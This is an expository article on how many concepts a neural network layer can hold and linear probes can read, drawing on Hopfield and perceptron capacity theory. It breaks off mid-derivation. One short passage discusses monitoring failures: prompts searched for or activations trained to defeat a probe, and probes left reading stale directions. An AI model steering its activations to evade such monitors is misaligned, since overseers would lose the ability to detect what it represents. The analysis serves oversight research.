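# How many concepts a neural network can hold and a monitor can read: limits from statistical mechanics

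## Background: concepts as directions, interference and sharp thresholds

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of d numbers, called its activations, where d is the layer's width. In LLaMA-2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, d is 4,096. Researchers who want to oversee such a model from the inside try to read concepts from its activations, such as whether the text is in French or whether the speaker is lying. A concept here is any property of the input whose value the activations may encode (most of the literature says "feature"). How well this monitoring can work depends on how many concepts a layer can hold before they interfere with each other, and on whether reading them then gets worse gradually or suddenly.

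In the 1980s, physicists were working on questions closely related to both of these. Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of very large collections of parts, such as the molecules in a bucket of water, from the rules that the parts follow. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) shows that the method carries over directly to a Hopfield network, an early model of memory, because the network has the same energy function as a disordered magnet, with neurons in place of magnetic atoms. Elizabeth Gardner's calculations for the perceptron, a single unit that sorts inputs by a weighted sum, started a line of research that is still active, as *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) recounts. Both models have sharp thresholds. For example, a Hopfield network that stores too many patterns abruptly loses them.

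### Concepts as directions

To connect those results to language models one needs a picture of how activations encode concepts. The usual one is the linear representation hypothesis. It gives each concept a direction in activation space, w, and treats the activations h as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value z of its concept on the current input:

h = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₙwₙ

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) repeats the classic example from word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The concepts can be complicated functions of the text, because only the step from concept values to activations has to be linear.

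It is still a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. The main tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn different dictionaries, and a broad concept in a small dictionary can split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such variation is compatible with a fixed underlying set of directions, because a small dictionary should pick up only the most common ones. They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. This is decent evidence that many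 of the directions are real properties of those models, but the chat models that a monitor would watch may differ. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also list exceptions, including quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that take up several dimensions. The formula is probably a good approximation for many concepts, but the extent of the exceptions is unknown.

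In d dimensions at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular. Language models seem to need far more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues therefore took up the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. (A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts does not prove superposition. Put two concepts on perpendicular directions, rotate both by 45 degrees, and each of the two neurons responds to both concepts although the directions do not overlap at all.)

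Overlap has a price. A linear readout, or probe, estimates concept i by a weighted sum of the activations, with weights b. Substituting the formula for h gives

b·h = zᵢ(b·wᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(b·wⱼ) over all other concepts j

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference, the error that other active concepts add to the reading. Elhage and colleagues argue that a network can tolerate interference because concepts are sparse, meaning that only a small number k of the n concepts are active on any one input. A nonlinear step after the weighted sum can then filter out much of the small remaining error.

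### Two concepts in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through a case small enough to solve by hand. Two concepts are independently active, each with value 1 on a random fraction p of inputs. The layer has one dimension. The first concept gets the direction +1 and the second gets −1, so h = z₁ − z₂.

One way to decode h uses a ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU(h) then serves as the reading of concept 1, and ReLU(−h) as the reading of concept 2. The alternative is the best linear estimate of concept 1, which works out to p + h/2. With p = 0.01 the readings of concept 1 are:

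| Active concepts | h | True value | ReLU reading | Best linear reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| only concept 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| only concept 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.49 |
| both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU reading is wrong only when both concepts are active, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs. The standard score is R², the share of a concept's variance that the reading accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Each concept has variance p(1 − p), so the ReLU decoder has R² = 1 − p/(1 − p). This is 0.99 at p = 0.01 and approaches 1 as the concepts get rarer.

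Rarity does nothing for the linear decoder. The covariance of z₁ with h is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is twice that, so the squared correlation, which is the best R² a linear estimate can reach, equals 1/2 for every p. The reason is visible in the table. A linear reading has to fall when concept 2 appears by exactly as much as it rises when concept 1 appears. (For common concepts the order reverses: above p = 1/3 the ReLU decoder does worse than the linear one.)

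A monitor often only has to detect whether a concept is active, and h can do this almost perfectly even though its R² is only 1/2. Shi and colleagues do not compute how well h detects concepts, but the table gives enough information to do so. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. For concept 1, the AUROC is 1 − p/2 + p²/2, or 0.995 at p = 0.01. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) makes the same distinction between reconstruction and detection in general terms. When there are more concepts than dimensions, no linear readout can reproduce all their values exactly, but a linear score with a cut-off can sometimes identify the active ones without error. Many results on superposition appear to conflict because some are about reconstruction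 and others are about detection.

### How many directions fit

One dimension has room for only two directions, which are opposite, but a high-dimensional space has room for far more directions that barely overlap. The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is their inner product, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. If the vectors are random and we rotate the space so that the first points along an axis, their overlap is a single coordinate of the second. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the overlap has a typical size of 1/√d. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes two random vectors in high dimensions as almost always almost orthogonal. At d = 4,096, a width that Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, lists for both LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, the typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016.

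The number of directions that fit in d dimensions depends on the tolerance ε, the largest overlap allowed between any pair. By a standard bound, two random unit vectors exceed this tolerance with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/2). A random set of fewer than exp(dε²/4) directions therefore contains, on average, less than one pair that exceeds the tolerance, so some set of that size contains none. The number grows exponentially with the width d, and doubling d squares it. *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018) credits Kainen and Kůrková with discovering these exponentially large sets in 1993. For d = 4,096, the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions at a tolerance of 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ at 0.2. These are lower bounds, so better constructions may fit more.

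There is a limit in the other direction too. However cleverly one arranges n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, some pair overlaps by at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

This is the Welch bound. According to *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009), Welch was interested in communications, where signals on different channels should correlate as little as possible. The proof puts all the pairwise overlaps in an n-by-n table. The diagonal entries are 1, so the eigenvalues add up to n, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least n²/d, the value it takes when all d are equal. This sum also equals the sum of the squared entries in the table. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and averaging over the remaining n(n − 1) entries gives the expression under the root. As n grows far beyond d, the bound tends to 1/√d, the same 1/64 as before.

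When concepts greatly outnumber dimensions, random directions overlap about as little, on average, as any arrangement can. Borobia and colleagues compared the average squared interference under the best linear readout with its theoretical minimum. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum. All 40 released decoder matrices they examined, most of them from sparse autoencoders, lay further above the minimum than random matrices of the same shape, by between 0.55% and 20%. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.65% of the minimum, so most of the excess seems to come from what the model had learned. Modelling a trained network's concepts as random directions therefore slightly underestimates their average interference. A few pairs of related concepts could also overlap heavily without raising the average much.

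### Reading sums: typical and worst cases

Being able to pack 10¹⁷ directions into a layer of width 4,096 does not mean the layer can hold 10¹⁷ concepts, because packing limits only the overlap between pairs of directions, while an activation is a sum of many. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has overlap −1/2, the smallest in magnitude that the Welch bound allows for three vectors in two dimensions. If only one concept is active, a ReLU decoder reads it perfectly. If all three are equally active, the directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one in which no concept is active.

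In less extreme cases, interference grows with the number of active concepts, at a rate that depends on whether the errors line up. Suppose 100 other concepts are active at strength 1, in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, while a probe tests for one more. Each contributes an error of about 1/64. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and total about √100/64, or 0.16, which is easy to tell from a signal of 1. If all the errors have the same sign, they add up to 100/64, or about 1.6, which exceeds the signal. One proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) rules this out simply by requiring every overlap to stay below the permitted error divided by k, the number of active concepts, which takes considerably more width.

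These two figures illustrate two kinds of theory. A worst-case result holds for every allowed input. The main theorems of Garg and colleagues, for example, cover every input on which at most k concepts are active. A typical-case result, the kind physicists usually calculate, holds for random data with a probability that approaches one as the system grows. *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) acknowledges that the physicists' methods cannot give a worst-case guarantee, but notes that worst-case analysis often reveals little about usual performance and that the worst case becomes exponentially rare in large systems. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) adds that the traditional worst-case bounds look extremely loose compared with how deep networks perform in practice. Worst-case bounds can also miss the thresholds. Cui recalls that the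 bounds then dominant in computer science described a smooth improvement as a model saw more examples, while the physicists' calculations revealed abrupt jumps to perfect performance.

None of these works discusses monitoring, so any implications for it are inferences. Averages over random data are a fair guide when nobody has picked the data. If a user searches for prompts that defeat a probe, or training has rewarded a model for activations that evade one, the inputs are no longer random draws, and a worst case that is exponentially rare by chance may occur regularly.

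### Loads, limits and jumps

The physicists' thresholds are values of the load α = P/N, where P is the number of patterns a network has to store or sort and N is the number of its units or inputs. The calculations let P and N grow without limit while α stays fixed, which physicists call the large-system or thermodynamic limit. Random fluctuations then average out, and the outcome depends only on α. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) explains that the perceptron's probability of success becomes a step function of α, equal to 1 below a critical load and 0 above it.

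No finite system has a perfectly sharp step. Hohm points out that a bucket of water holds a finite number of molecules, around 10²⁵, so its properties change smoothly with temperature even at the freezing point. The change is just too steep to distinguish from a jump. A layer of a language model has only thousands of units, so its thresholds should be visibly rounded. The amount of rounding depends on the problem, although *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* notes that small systems often behave remarkably like infinite ones.

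Physicists describe what changes at a threshold with an order parameter, a single quantity whose value shows which state, or phase, the system is in. For a memory network, it can be the overlap between the network's current state and a stored pattern, which is near 1 when retrieval works and near 0 when it fails. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) includes a primer on how such a quantity behaves. In the large-system limit, the order parameter m settles at the lowest point of some function S(m), whose shape changes with a control such as load, temperature or the amount of training data.

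A simple example is S = rm²/2 + m⁴/4, where r is the control parameter and m is the order parameter. When r is positive, S is lowest at m = 0. When r is negative, S is lowest at m = ±√(−r). As r falls below zero, the order parameter grows from zero in size without a jump, but its rate of change is discontinuous at r = 0. This is called a continuous, or second-order, transition.

The primer's example of the other kind, with convenient numbers filled in, is S = rm²/2 − m⁴ + m⁶/2. When r is large, there is again a single valley, at m = 0. As r falls below 4/3, a second, shallower valley appears away from zero. At r = 1 the valleys at m = 0 and m = 1 are equally deep. Below that the outer one is deeper, so the lowest point jumps from 0 to 1, which is a first-order transition. The valley at zero remains until r reaches 0, so a system can stay in its old state after a better one has become available.

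Before a continuous transition, the valley flattens and the order parameter fluctuates more and more, which in principle gives a warning. Lavie and colleagues note that the order parameter need not show any smooth precursor before a first-order transition. They also describe a crossover, a fast change that stays smooth however large the system gets. A steep curve from one model is not enough to distinguish the three. One would have to measure models of several sizes and check whether the curve sharpens as size increases.

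Researchers use the word "capacity" for nearly all the limits in this field, but they don't always count the same thing. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven meanings in the literature on superposition alone. Two such counts can differ greatly, as with the number of directions that fit into a space and the number of concepts one can read from their sums. The counts discussed below are the patterns a Hopfield network can retrieve, the examples a perceptron can sort, the object categories a linear readout can separate, the facts a weight matrix can store, the concepts linear probes can read all at once, the concepts a layer can compute as well as hold, and the concepts that receive their own direction in training.

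## The Hopfield network: how many memories before retrieval collapses

A Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982, is a memory that restores damaged patterns. Its capacity is the number of patterns it can store, where each pattern specifies the state of every unit in the network. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) gives an example in which a network of 400 units stores 18 random patterns. When Dehghani flips 28% of the units in one pattern and runs the network, it recovers the original pattern exactly.

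Each of the N units has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1, and a stored pattern ξ is a list of N such values. In the standard calculation every entry of every pattern is an independent coin flip. The weight between units i and j is

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) × (the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over all P stored patterns)

This is the Hebbian rule, named after Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that joint activity changes the connection between neurons. Each pattern raises the weight between two units if they agree and lowers it if they differ. No unit connects to itself.

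To retrieve a memory, the network updates one unit at a time. The unit's field hᵢ is the sum of Jᵢⱼsⱼ over all other units, and its new state is the sign of that field. These updates never raise the energy

E = −½ × (the sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all i ≠ j)

A unit flips only if its old state sᵢ has the opposite sign to its field hᵢ. The flip changes the energy by 2sᵢhᵢ, which is negative, so every flip lowers the energy. Since the number of possible states is finite, the network must reach a state in which no unit flips. Such a state is an attractor if the network also returns to it after some of its units have flipped. This proof requires symmetric weights and one update at a time (if all units update together, the network can alternate between two states forever). It doesn't guarantee that the network ends in the right memory.

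The overlap m between the network's state and a stored pattern is the average of ξᵢsᵢ over all N units. With Hebbian weights, the energy E is −N/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps with all stored patterns, plus a constant. States that resemble a stored pattern therefore have low energy.

### Signal and noise on one unit

Suppose the network is exactly in one of its stored patterns, and consider whether a given unit keeps its state. Substituting the weights into the unit's field gives one group of terms from that pattern and another from all the other patterns.

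The pattern's own terms each equal ξᵢ/N. There are N − 1 of them, so they add up to almost exactly ξᵢ, a signal of size 1 with the correct sign. The other patterns contribute (P − 1)(N − 1) terms of size 1/N with random signs. Each has variance 1/N², so together they have a variance of about PN/N² = P/N, which is the load α. Multiplying the field by the correct state gives

ξᵢhᵢ = 1 + noise with variance α

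The noise is a sum of many small terms, so it is roughly normally distributed. The unit flips to the wrong state if the noise falls below −1, which has probability

½ erfc(1/√(2α))

where erfc is the complementary error function, the standard way of writing the tail of a normal distribution. At α = 0.138 this is about 0.4%. A network of 1,000 units that stores 138 patterns would get about four units wrong in the first round of updates.

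According to this formula, the error rate rises smoothly with load, from 0.08% at a load of 0.10 to 0.4% at 0.138 and 1.3% at 0.20, with no sign of a collapse.

The formula does give a limit for perfect storage. The tail probability shrinks roughly as exp(−N/(2P)), so the expected number of wrong units in a given pattern stays below one as long as P is less than about N/(2 ln N). If all P patterns must be free of errors, any of N × P units could go wrong, and the limit halves to N/(4 ln N). *A Mathematical Analysis of Hierarchical Hopfield Models* (Heydenreich, Hirsch and Löwe, 2026) states the general result that perfect reconstruction allows on the order of N/log N patterns and almost perfect reconstruction allows on the order of N. For N = 4,096, the width of LLaMA-2 7B, the two perfect-storage formulas give 246 and 123 patterns, and the limit for almost perfect retrieval, 0.138N, gives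 565.

### Where 0.138 comes from

Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky derived this number, which is not in Hopfield's 1982 paper, a few years later. They followed what happens after the first few units flip. These are the units that the other stored patterns push hardest, so flipping them moves the state slightly towards those patterns. This strengthens the noise on every unit, and more of them may flip.

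To find out where this process stops, the three physicists used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique that averages the logarithm of a quantity over random data by working with several copies of the system. In Dehghani's account of the result, the feedback raises the noise variance from α to αr, where r = 1/(1 − C)² and C measures how strongly the units respond to a small change in their fields. The overlap m, the response C and the factor r depend on each other, which gives three equations. When the updates contain no randomness, a little algebra reduces them to one:

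√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) exp(−y²), with m = erf(y)

Here erf is 1 − erfc, and y is the signal-to-noise ratio divided by √2. As y increases from zero, the right-hand side rises from 0 to a maximum of about 0.525 at y = 1.51, then falls. Solutions with a nonzero overlap therefore exist only up to α = 0.525²/2, or about 0.138. Below this load, one solution is stable, with m close to 1, and the other is unstable, with a smaller overlap. The two merge at the limit and disappear above it.

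The overlap at that point is erf(1.51), or 0.967, so about 1.6% of the units are wrong. The feedback has raised the noise variance from 0.138 to about 0.205. With slightly more patterns, the only remaining solution is m = 0. The network therefore goes abruptly from retrieving all its patterns almost perfectly to retrieving none, which is a first-order transition. The calculation assumes that all the copies in the replica method are equivalent, which is not quite true. Correcting for this moves the limit only from 0.1379 to 0.1382.

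The replica calculation also gives a phase diagram, which shows how the network behaves at each load and temperature, where temperature means the amount of randomness in the updates. In the retrieval phase, the network can stay close to a stored pattern. In the spin-glass phase, the units also freeze, but into arrangements that have no substantial overlap with any one pattern. At high temperature, they don't freeze. A memory can remain stable even after spin-glass states have become lower in energy, because it is still a local minimum of the energy. That minimum disappears at a load of 0.138.

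Even well below that load, some valleys don't correspond to any stored pattern. Suppose each unit takes the majority value of three stored patterns. The resulting state differs from each pattern only at the quarter of units where the other two both have the opposite value, so its overlap with each is 1/2. Its energy is −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a pure memory, but it can still be stable, in which case the network can settle into it. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes mixtures of an odd number of patterns as the most common spurious attractors.

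### How much depends on the rule and the patterns

The number 0.138 belongs to Hebbian weights and independent, evenly balanced patterns. Correlated patterns interfere more and lower the capacity. Yampolskaya and Mehta describe a remedy, the projection rule, which uses the inverse of the matrix of overlaps between patterns to cancel the interference. Dehghani notes that better rules can approach P = N for suitable criteria. (Gardner's calculation for the perceptron covers the best weights that any rule could find.)

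A network can store many more patterns if they are sparse. Löwe and Vermet (2026), in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*, study patterns in which each unit is active with probability (ln N)/N, or about eight active units out of 4,096. With ordinary pairwise weights and a threshold that keeps most units silent, they prove that a given pattern is stable with high probability for P up to some constant times N²/(ln N)². But each sparse pattern holds less information, of order (ln N)² instead of N, so the total is of order N² for both sparse and dense patterns. The number of weights is also of order N², so sparsity seems to divide the same storage into more, smaller items. The theorem doesn't cover the stability of all patterns at once or recovery from a damaged cue, so it doesn't settle whether retrieval of sparse patterns also collapses abruptly.

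Bounding the weights makes a Hopfield network forget old patterns gradually instead of losing all of them when it stores too many. In 1986 Giorgio Parisi proposed adding each new pattern to the weights as usual but clipping any weight that goes above A or below −A. Lepre (2026) analyzes this rule in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*. Every time a weight hits the bound, it loses some of the trace of earlier patterns. A pattern's signal therefore fades as the network stores roughly A²N newer ones, while the noise is the same for patterns of every age. Raising A slows the fading but adds noise. At the best value, A ≈ 0.35, the network can retrieve about the last 0.04N patterns, however many it has stored. This is less than a third of the limit with unbounded weights.

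The collection of memories turns over gradually, but the network still loses each one suddenly. In the large-system limit, retrieval of a pattern goes from nearly perfect to none at a certain age. At the best bound, the overlap is still 0.97 when the pattern reaches that age. Lepre's simulations agree with the predicted memory span after extrapolation to large N, but the drop is more gradual in networks of the simulated sizes.

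A more basic objection is that the theory describes the network's final state, while a user may only need the network to pass close to the right pattern. For binary units that all update at once, the first step changes an overlap of m with that pattern to erf(m/√(2α)). At α = 0.2, well above capacity, this raises an overlap of 0.5 to 0.74. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (Clark, 2026) recounts an older result that such an initial improvement is possible up to α = 2/π, or about 0.64.

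Clark tracks how the network's state changes over time for units with continuous activity, for which the capacity is about 0.13 at the settings used. In simulations with 20,000 units at a load of 0.2, the overlap with the stored pattern first rises quickly, often to a high value, and then decays slowly because the landscape is still nearly flat where the valley around the pattern used to be. Clark plots the best overlap reached at any time against the initial overlap, and these curves change smoothly as the load passes the capacity. This considerably weakens the usual reading of the collapse, since only the ability to hold a memory indefinitely vanishes suddenly. If the memory is read after a few steps, the decline might be only gradual.

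### When overloading reveals shared features

The patterns so far were unrelated or nearly so. Real data has shared structure, and storing too much of it can have the opposite effect to a collapse. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (Negri, Lauditi and colleagues, 2023) starts from D random vectors with entries ±1, called features (directions, in the language of activations). Each stored example is a random weighted sum of all the features, with each entry replaced by its sign. The network stores P such examples with ordinary Hebbian weights and never receives the features.

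With few examples, the network retrieves the examples. Because they are correlated, retrieval fails once the load reaches a value below 0.138, and the network enters a spin-glass phase. If D is less than 0.138N, adding more examples eventually produces a third phase, in which the features become attractors. The network's overlap with the features jumps from zero to a high value, again in a first-order transition. Simulations with D = 0.03N agree well with this prediction.

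Each weight is a sum of ξᵢξⱼ over all examples. As the number of examples grows, the peculiarities of single examples average out, and the sum becomes proportional to the sum of fᵢfⱼ over the features f, which is what the Hebbian rule would have produced from the features themselves. The network can therefore store up to the usual limit of 0.138N features, but the number of examples required goes to infinity close to that limit.

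The follow-up *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of networks of 32,000 units, including cases in which each example combines only a few features. As examples were added, the stored ones were first stable, then lost, and then stable again. In that last phase, examples the network had never stored were also stable if they were built from the same features. Kalaj and colleagues attribute this generalisation to mixture states, which count as errors in the original model. Once the features are attractors, their mixtures are too, and each example is a mixture of features. The number of features for which this works grows in proportion to N if each example contains a fixed number of them, but only as √N if each example contains them all.

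A feature can be retrievable in principle but hard to discover. The network retrieves a feature if it starts close enough to that feature, but Kalaj and colleagues note that from a random start it almost always ends in a spin-glass state. They also note that there is no known way to find the features without some prior information about them.

### Dense associative memories

Another way to store more patterns is to change the energy function. In Hopfield's version, each stored pattern contributes the square of its overlap with the state. In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield proposed using a faster-growing function, such as the n-th power. Physicists had studied similar models in the 1980s. These networks are called dense associative memories.

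By the signal-to-noise argument, this helps because it raises the signal more than the noise. Without the factor 1/N, the state's overlap with the pattern being retrieved is N, while its overlap with any other random pattern is only about √N. With an n-th power in the energy, the push on a single unit grows as the (n − 1)-th power of the overlap. The signal is then of order Nⁿ⁻¹, and each other pattern contributes noise of order √(Nⁿ⁻¹). Because the noise terms have random signs, P patterns together contribute only √P times as much, so the signal exceeds the noise as long as P is at most of order Nⁿ⁻¹. For n = 2 this is the linear limit of the original network, and for n = 3 the limit is quadratic.

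Mete Demircigil and colleagues went further in 2017 by using an exponential function. They proved that up to exp(cN) random patterns remain stable for any c below (ln 2)/2, or almost 2^(N/2) patterns. Dehghani stresses that this holds for random patterns, which lie far apart. Patterns that are too similar can merge.

The limits for large networks compare as follows, with rough values for 4,096 units:

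| Network and task | Number of patterns | At N = 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hebbian, no wrong unit in any pattern | N/(4 ln N) | 123 |
| Hebbian, no wrong unit in a given pattern | N/(2 ln N) | 246 |
| Hebbian, retrieval with up to 1.6% of units wrong | 0.138N | 565 |
| Bounded weights, most recent patterns | 0.04N | about 160 |
| Cubic energy, no wrong unit in a given pattern | N²/(6 ln N) | about 336,000 |

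The extra capacity requires more weights. A cubic energy needs one for every triple of units, about N³/6 in all. It stores on the order of N² patterns of N bits each, or N³ bits, so the information per weight is of the same order as before. Hidden units with ordinary pairwise connections can replace the three-way weights, but this takes one hidden unit per pattern, so, as Clark points out, the capacity is again linear in the total number of units. The hidden units also have to be nonlinear in the right way. Heydenreich and colleagues show that if the energy of every hidden layer is quadratic, the capacity stays linear in the number of visible units, no matter how many layers there are.

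Higher-order interactions raise the threshold but do not remove the collapse. In Clark's analysis, stable retrieval in a network with three-way interactions also ends in a jump, at about 0.08N² patterns.

Dense memories have attracted interest mainly because of their link to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) brings in information from other positions in the text. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues studied a version with continuous states and an exponential interaction. One update replaces the state x by a weighted average of the stored patterns. A softmax function computes the weights from the inner products of x with the patterns. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the pattern with the largest inner product gets the largest weight. Attention compares a query vector with a set of key vectors, applies a softmax, and averages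 value vectors with the resulting weights. If the query is x and the keys and values are both the stored patterns, the two formulas are identical.

The identity is exact but applies narrowly. Dehghani points out that transformers normally use different keys and values, contain many other components, and apply a fixed stack of different layers instead of repeating one update until it settles. Attention's keys also come from the text that the model is currently processing, so the exponential capacity concerns how many items in that text a query could distinguish, not how many concepts a layer's activations can hold.

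### From patterns to concepts

The Hopfield limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron counts attractors, which are complete states of the network that the updates settle into one at a time. A concept in a language model is only part of a state. A sentence can be in French and also be a lie, and the activations then have to encode both. A state that overlaps with several stored patterns is usually a retrieval error in a Hopfield network, but a language model's state normally combines several concepts. Multiplying 0.138 by the 4,096 dimensions of a LLaMA-2 7B layer gives 565, but this is not an estimate of how many concepts the layer can hold.

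A recent associative memory comes closer to the second picture. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) describes a network whose visible units connect to hidden units that switch on above a threshold. Several hidden units can be on at once, and the visible state is the sum of their vectors, just as the linear representation hypothesis treats activations as a sum of directions. With enough visible units, every on-off combination of the H hidden units is stable, which gives 2ᴴ memories. A network with 784 visible and only 50 hidden units, trained on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, represented those images with 57,913 distinct stable states.

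That figure counts combinations of parts, though. Concepts correspond to the parts themselves, and there are only 50 of those. The theory also requires far more visible units than hidden ones, because the network has to work despite the interference from all its hidden units being on together. Superposition has the opposite ratio and relies on only a few concepts being active at once.

The same signal-to-noise calculation therefore applies to concepts, but with a different load. In a Hopfield network, all P stored patterns are in the weights, so they all add noise to every retrieval, and the variance of that noise is P/N. When a probe reads a concept from activations, as in the earlier example with 100 active concepts, only the k other active concepts add noise. For random directions, the variance is then k/d, regardless of the total number of concepts.

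The sudden collapse carries over less well to probes. It happens in a Hopfield network because each wrong unit adds error to the fields of all the others. A probe computes one weighted sum and changes nothing in the model, so its error should follow the first-step formula, which has no jump at 0.138. This suggests that a probe would get worse gradually as more concepts become active, though that is an inference, since none of these works discusses probes. Errors could still build up in the model itself, because later layers compute with the errors of earlier ones and the text it generates returns as input. The Hopfield calculation can't predict whether they do, since it relies on symmetric weights and on repeating the same update until the state settles.

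The transition that Negri and colleagues found may be more relevant to monitoring. It comes from adding examples, and it changes which directions the weights support. If something similar happens when a language model trains on more data, a probe fitted before the transition could measure a direction that the model no longer uses.

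## The perceptron: how many examples one linear readout can sort

The Hopfield limit of 0.138 patterns per unit applies to Hebbian weights. To find the limit for the best possible weights, we can treat each unit as a separate perceptron that computes its state from the states of the others. A linear probe with a cut-off is also a perceptron, with activations as its inputs, so perceptron results apply to monitoring more directly than the Hopfield results do.

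Capacity here means the number of examples a perceptron can sort. Each example is a list x of N numbers with a label y, either +1 or −1. The perceptron sorts P examples if a single weight vector w gives w·x the same sign as y for every example. In the standard problem, the labels are set by coin flips, so the perceptron can only memorise them.

### Cover's count

P examples can be sorted into two classes in 2ᴾ ways, and in 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for how many of these a perceptron can produce. The formula also appears in his 1964 report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, which credits earlier proofs going back to the geometer Ludwig Schläfli. It assumes only that the examples are in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent.

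With two inputs, the boundary w·x = 0 is a line through the origin. As w makes a full turn, the line crosses each example twice, changing one label each time, so the perceptron can produce 2P labelings of P examples. This covers all four labelings of two examples, six of the eight for three, and eight of the sixteen for four.

For larger N, let C(P, N) be the number of labelings that the perceptron can sort, and add one more example. If a boundary that sorts the old examples can pass exactly through the new one, a slight tilt puts the new example on either side, so both labels are possible. Otherwise only one is. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, explains why both labels are possible in exactly C(P, N − 1) cases: forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension. This gives

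C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1)

and applying it repeatedly leads to

C(P, N) = 2 × (the sum of the binomial coefficients "P − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to N − 1)

Dividing this count by 2ᴾ gives the fraction of labelings that a perceptron can sort, which equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most N − 1 heads. If P is no larger than N, there are at most N − 1 tosses, so this always happens and the perceptron can sort every labeling. If P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, so either heads or tails comes up at most N − 1 times, but not both. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the perceptron can sort exactly half of all labelings, whatever N is.

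Cover also considered adding randomly labeled examples until the perceptron can no longer sort them. The number that fit has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get N heads, so its mean is 2N and its standard deviation is √(2N). For N = 4,096, the width of LLaMA-2 7B, the mean is 8,192 examples and the standard deviation is about 90. A perceptron of this width can sort about 98% of the labelings of 8,000 examples but only about 1% of the labelings of 8,400, so the threshold for this task is fairly sharp at the size of a language model's layer.

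Cover therefore proposed two examples per adjustable weight as the natural capacity of such a device, which confirmed a conjecture from earlier experiments. The same capacity holds for curved boundaries, provided the boundary's formula is linear in its weights. A probe that uses 4,096 activations plus all their squares and pairwise products has about 8.4 million weights, so it could memorise about 16.8 million random labels. Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity*, replaced the sign function at the output with an oscillating function and found that the capacity grows without limit as the frequency increases.

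### Gardner's volume of solutions

In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner, partly in joint work with Bernard Derrida, fixed the examples and their labels and asked what fraction V of all weight vectors sorts them correctly. Each additional example rules out some weight vectors, so V shrinks, and the capacity is the load α = P/N at which no weight vectors remain. Her method gives the same answer as Cover's count for the basic task, but it can also handle extra requirements, such as a safety margin or restricted weights.

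The length of w doesn't affect the sign of w·x, so the calculation gives every weight vector the length √N. The entries of the examples are random and equal to ±1. The perceptron has to satisfy

y(w·x)/√N > κ

for every example, where κ is the margin, the distance from the boundary that each example must keep. A weight vector unrelated to the example gives the left-hand side a typical size of 1.

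Averaging V itself over random examples does not reveal the capacity. With κ = 0, any given weight vector gets each random label right with probability 1/2, so the average of V is exactly 2⁻ᴾ at every load. Above the capacity, a few lucky sets of labels keep the average positive although V is zero for almost all the others. Gardner therefore averaged the logarithm of V, which describes the typical case, with the replica method:

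average of ln V = the limit of (average of Vⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to 0

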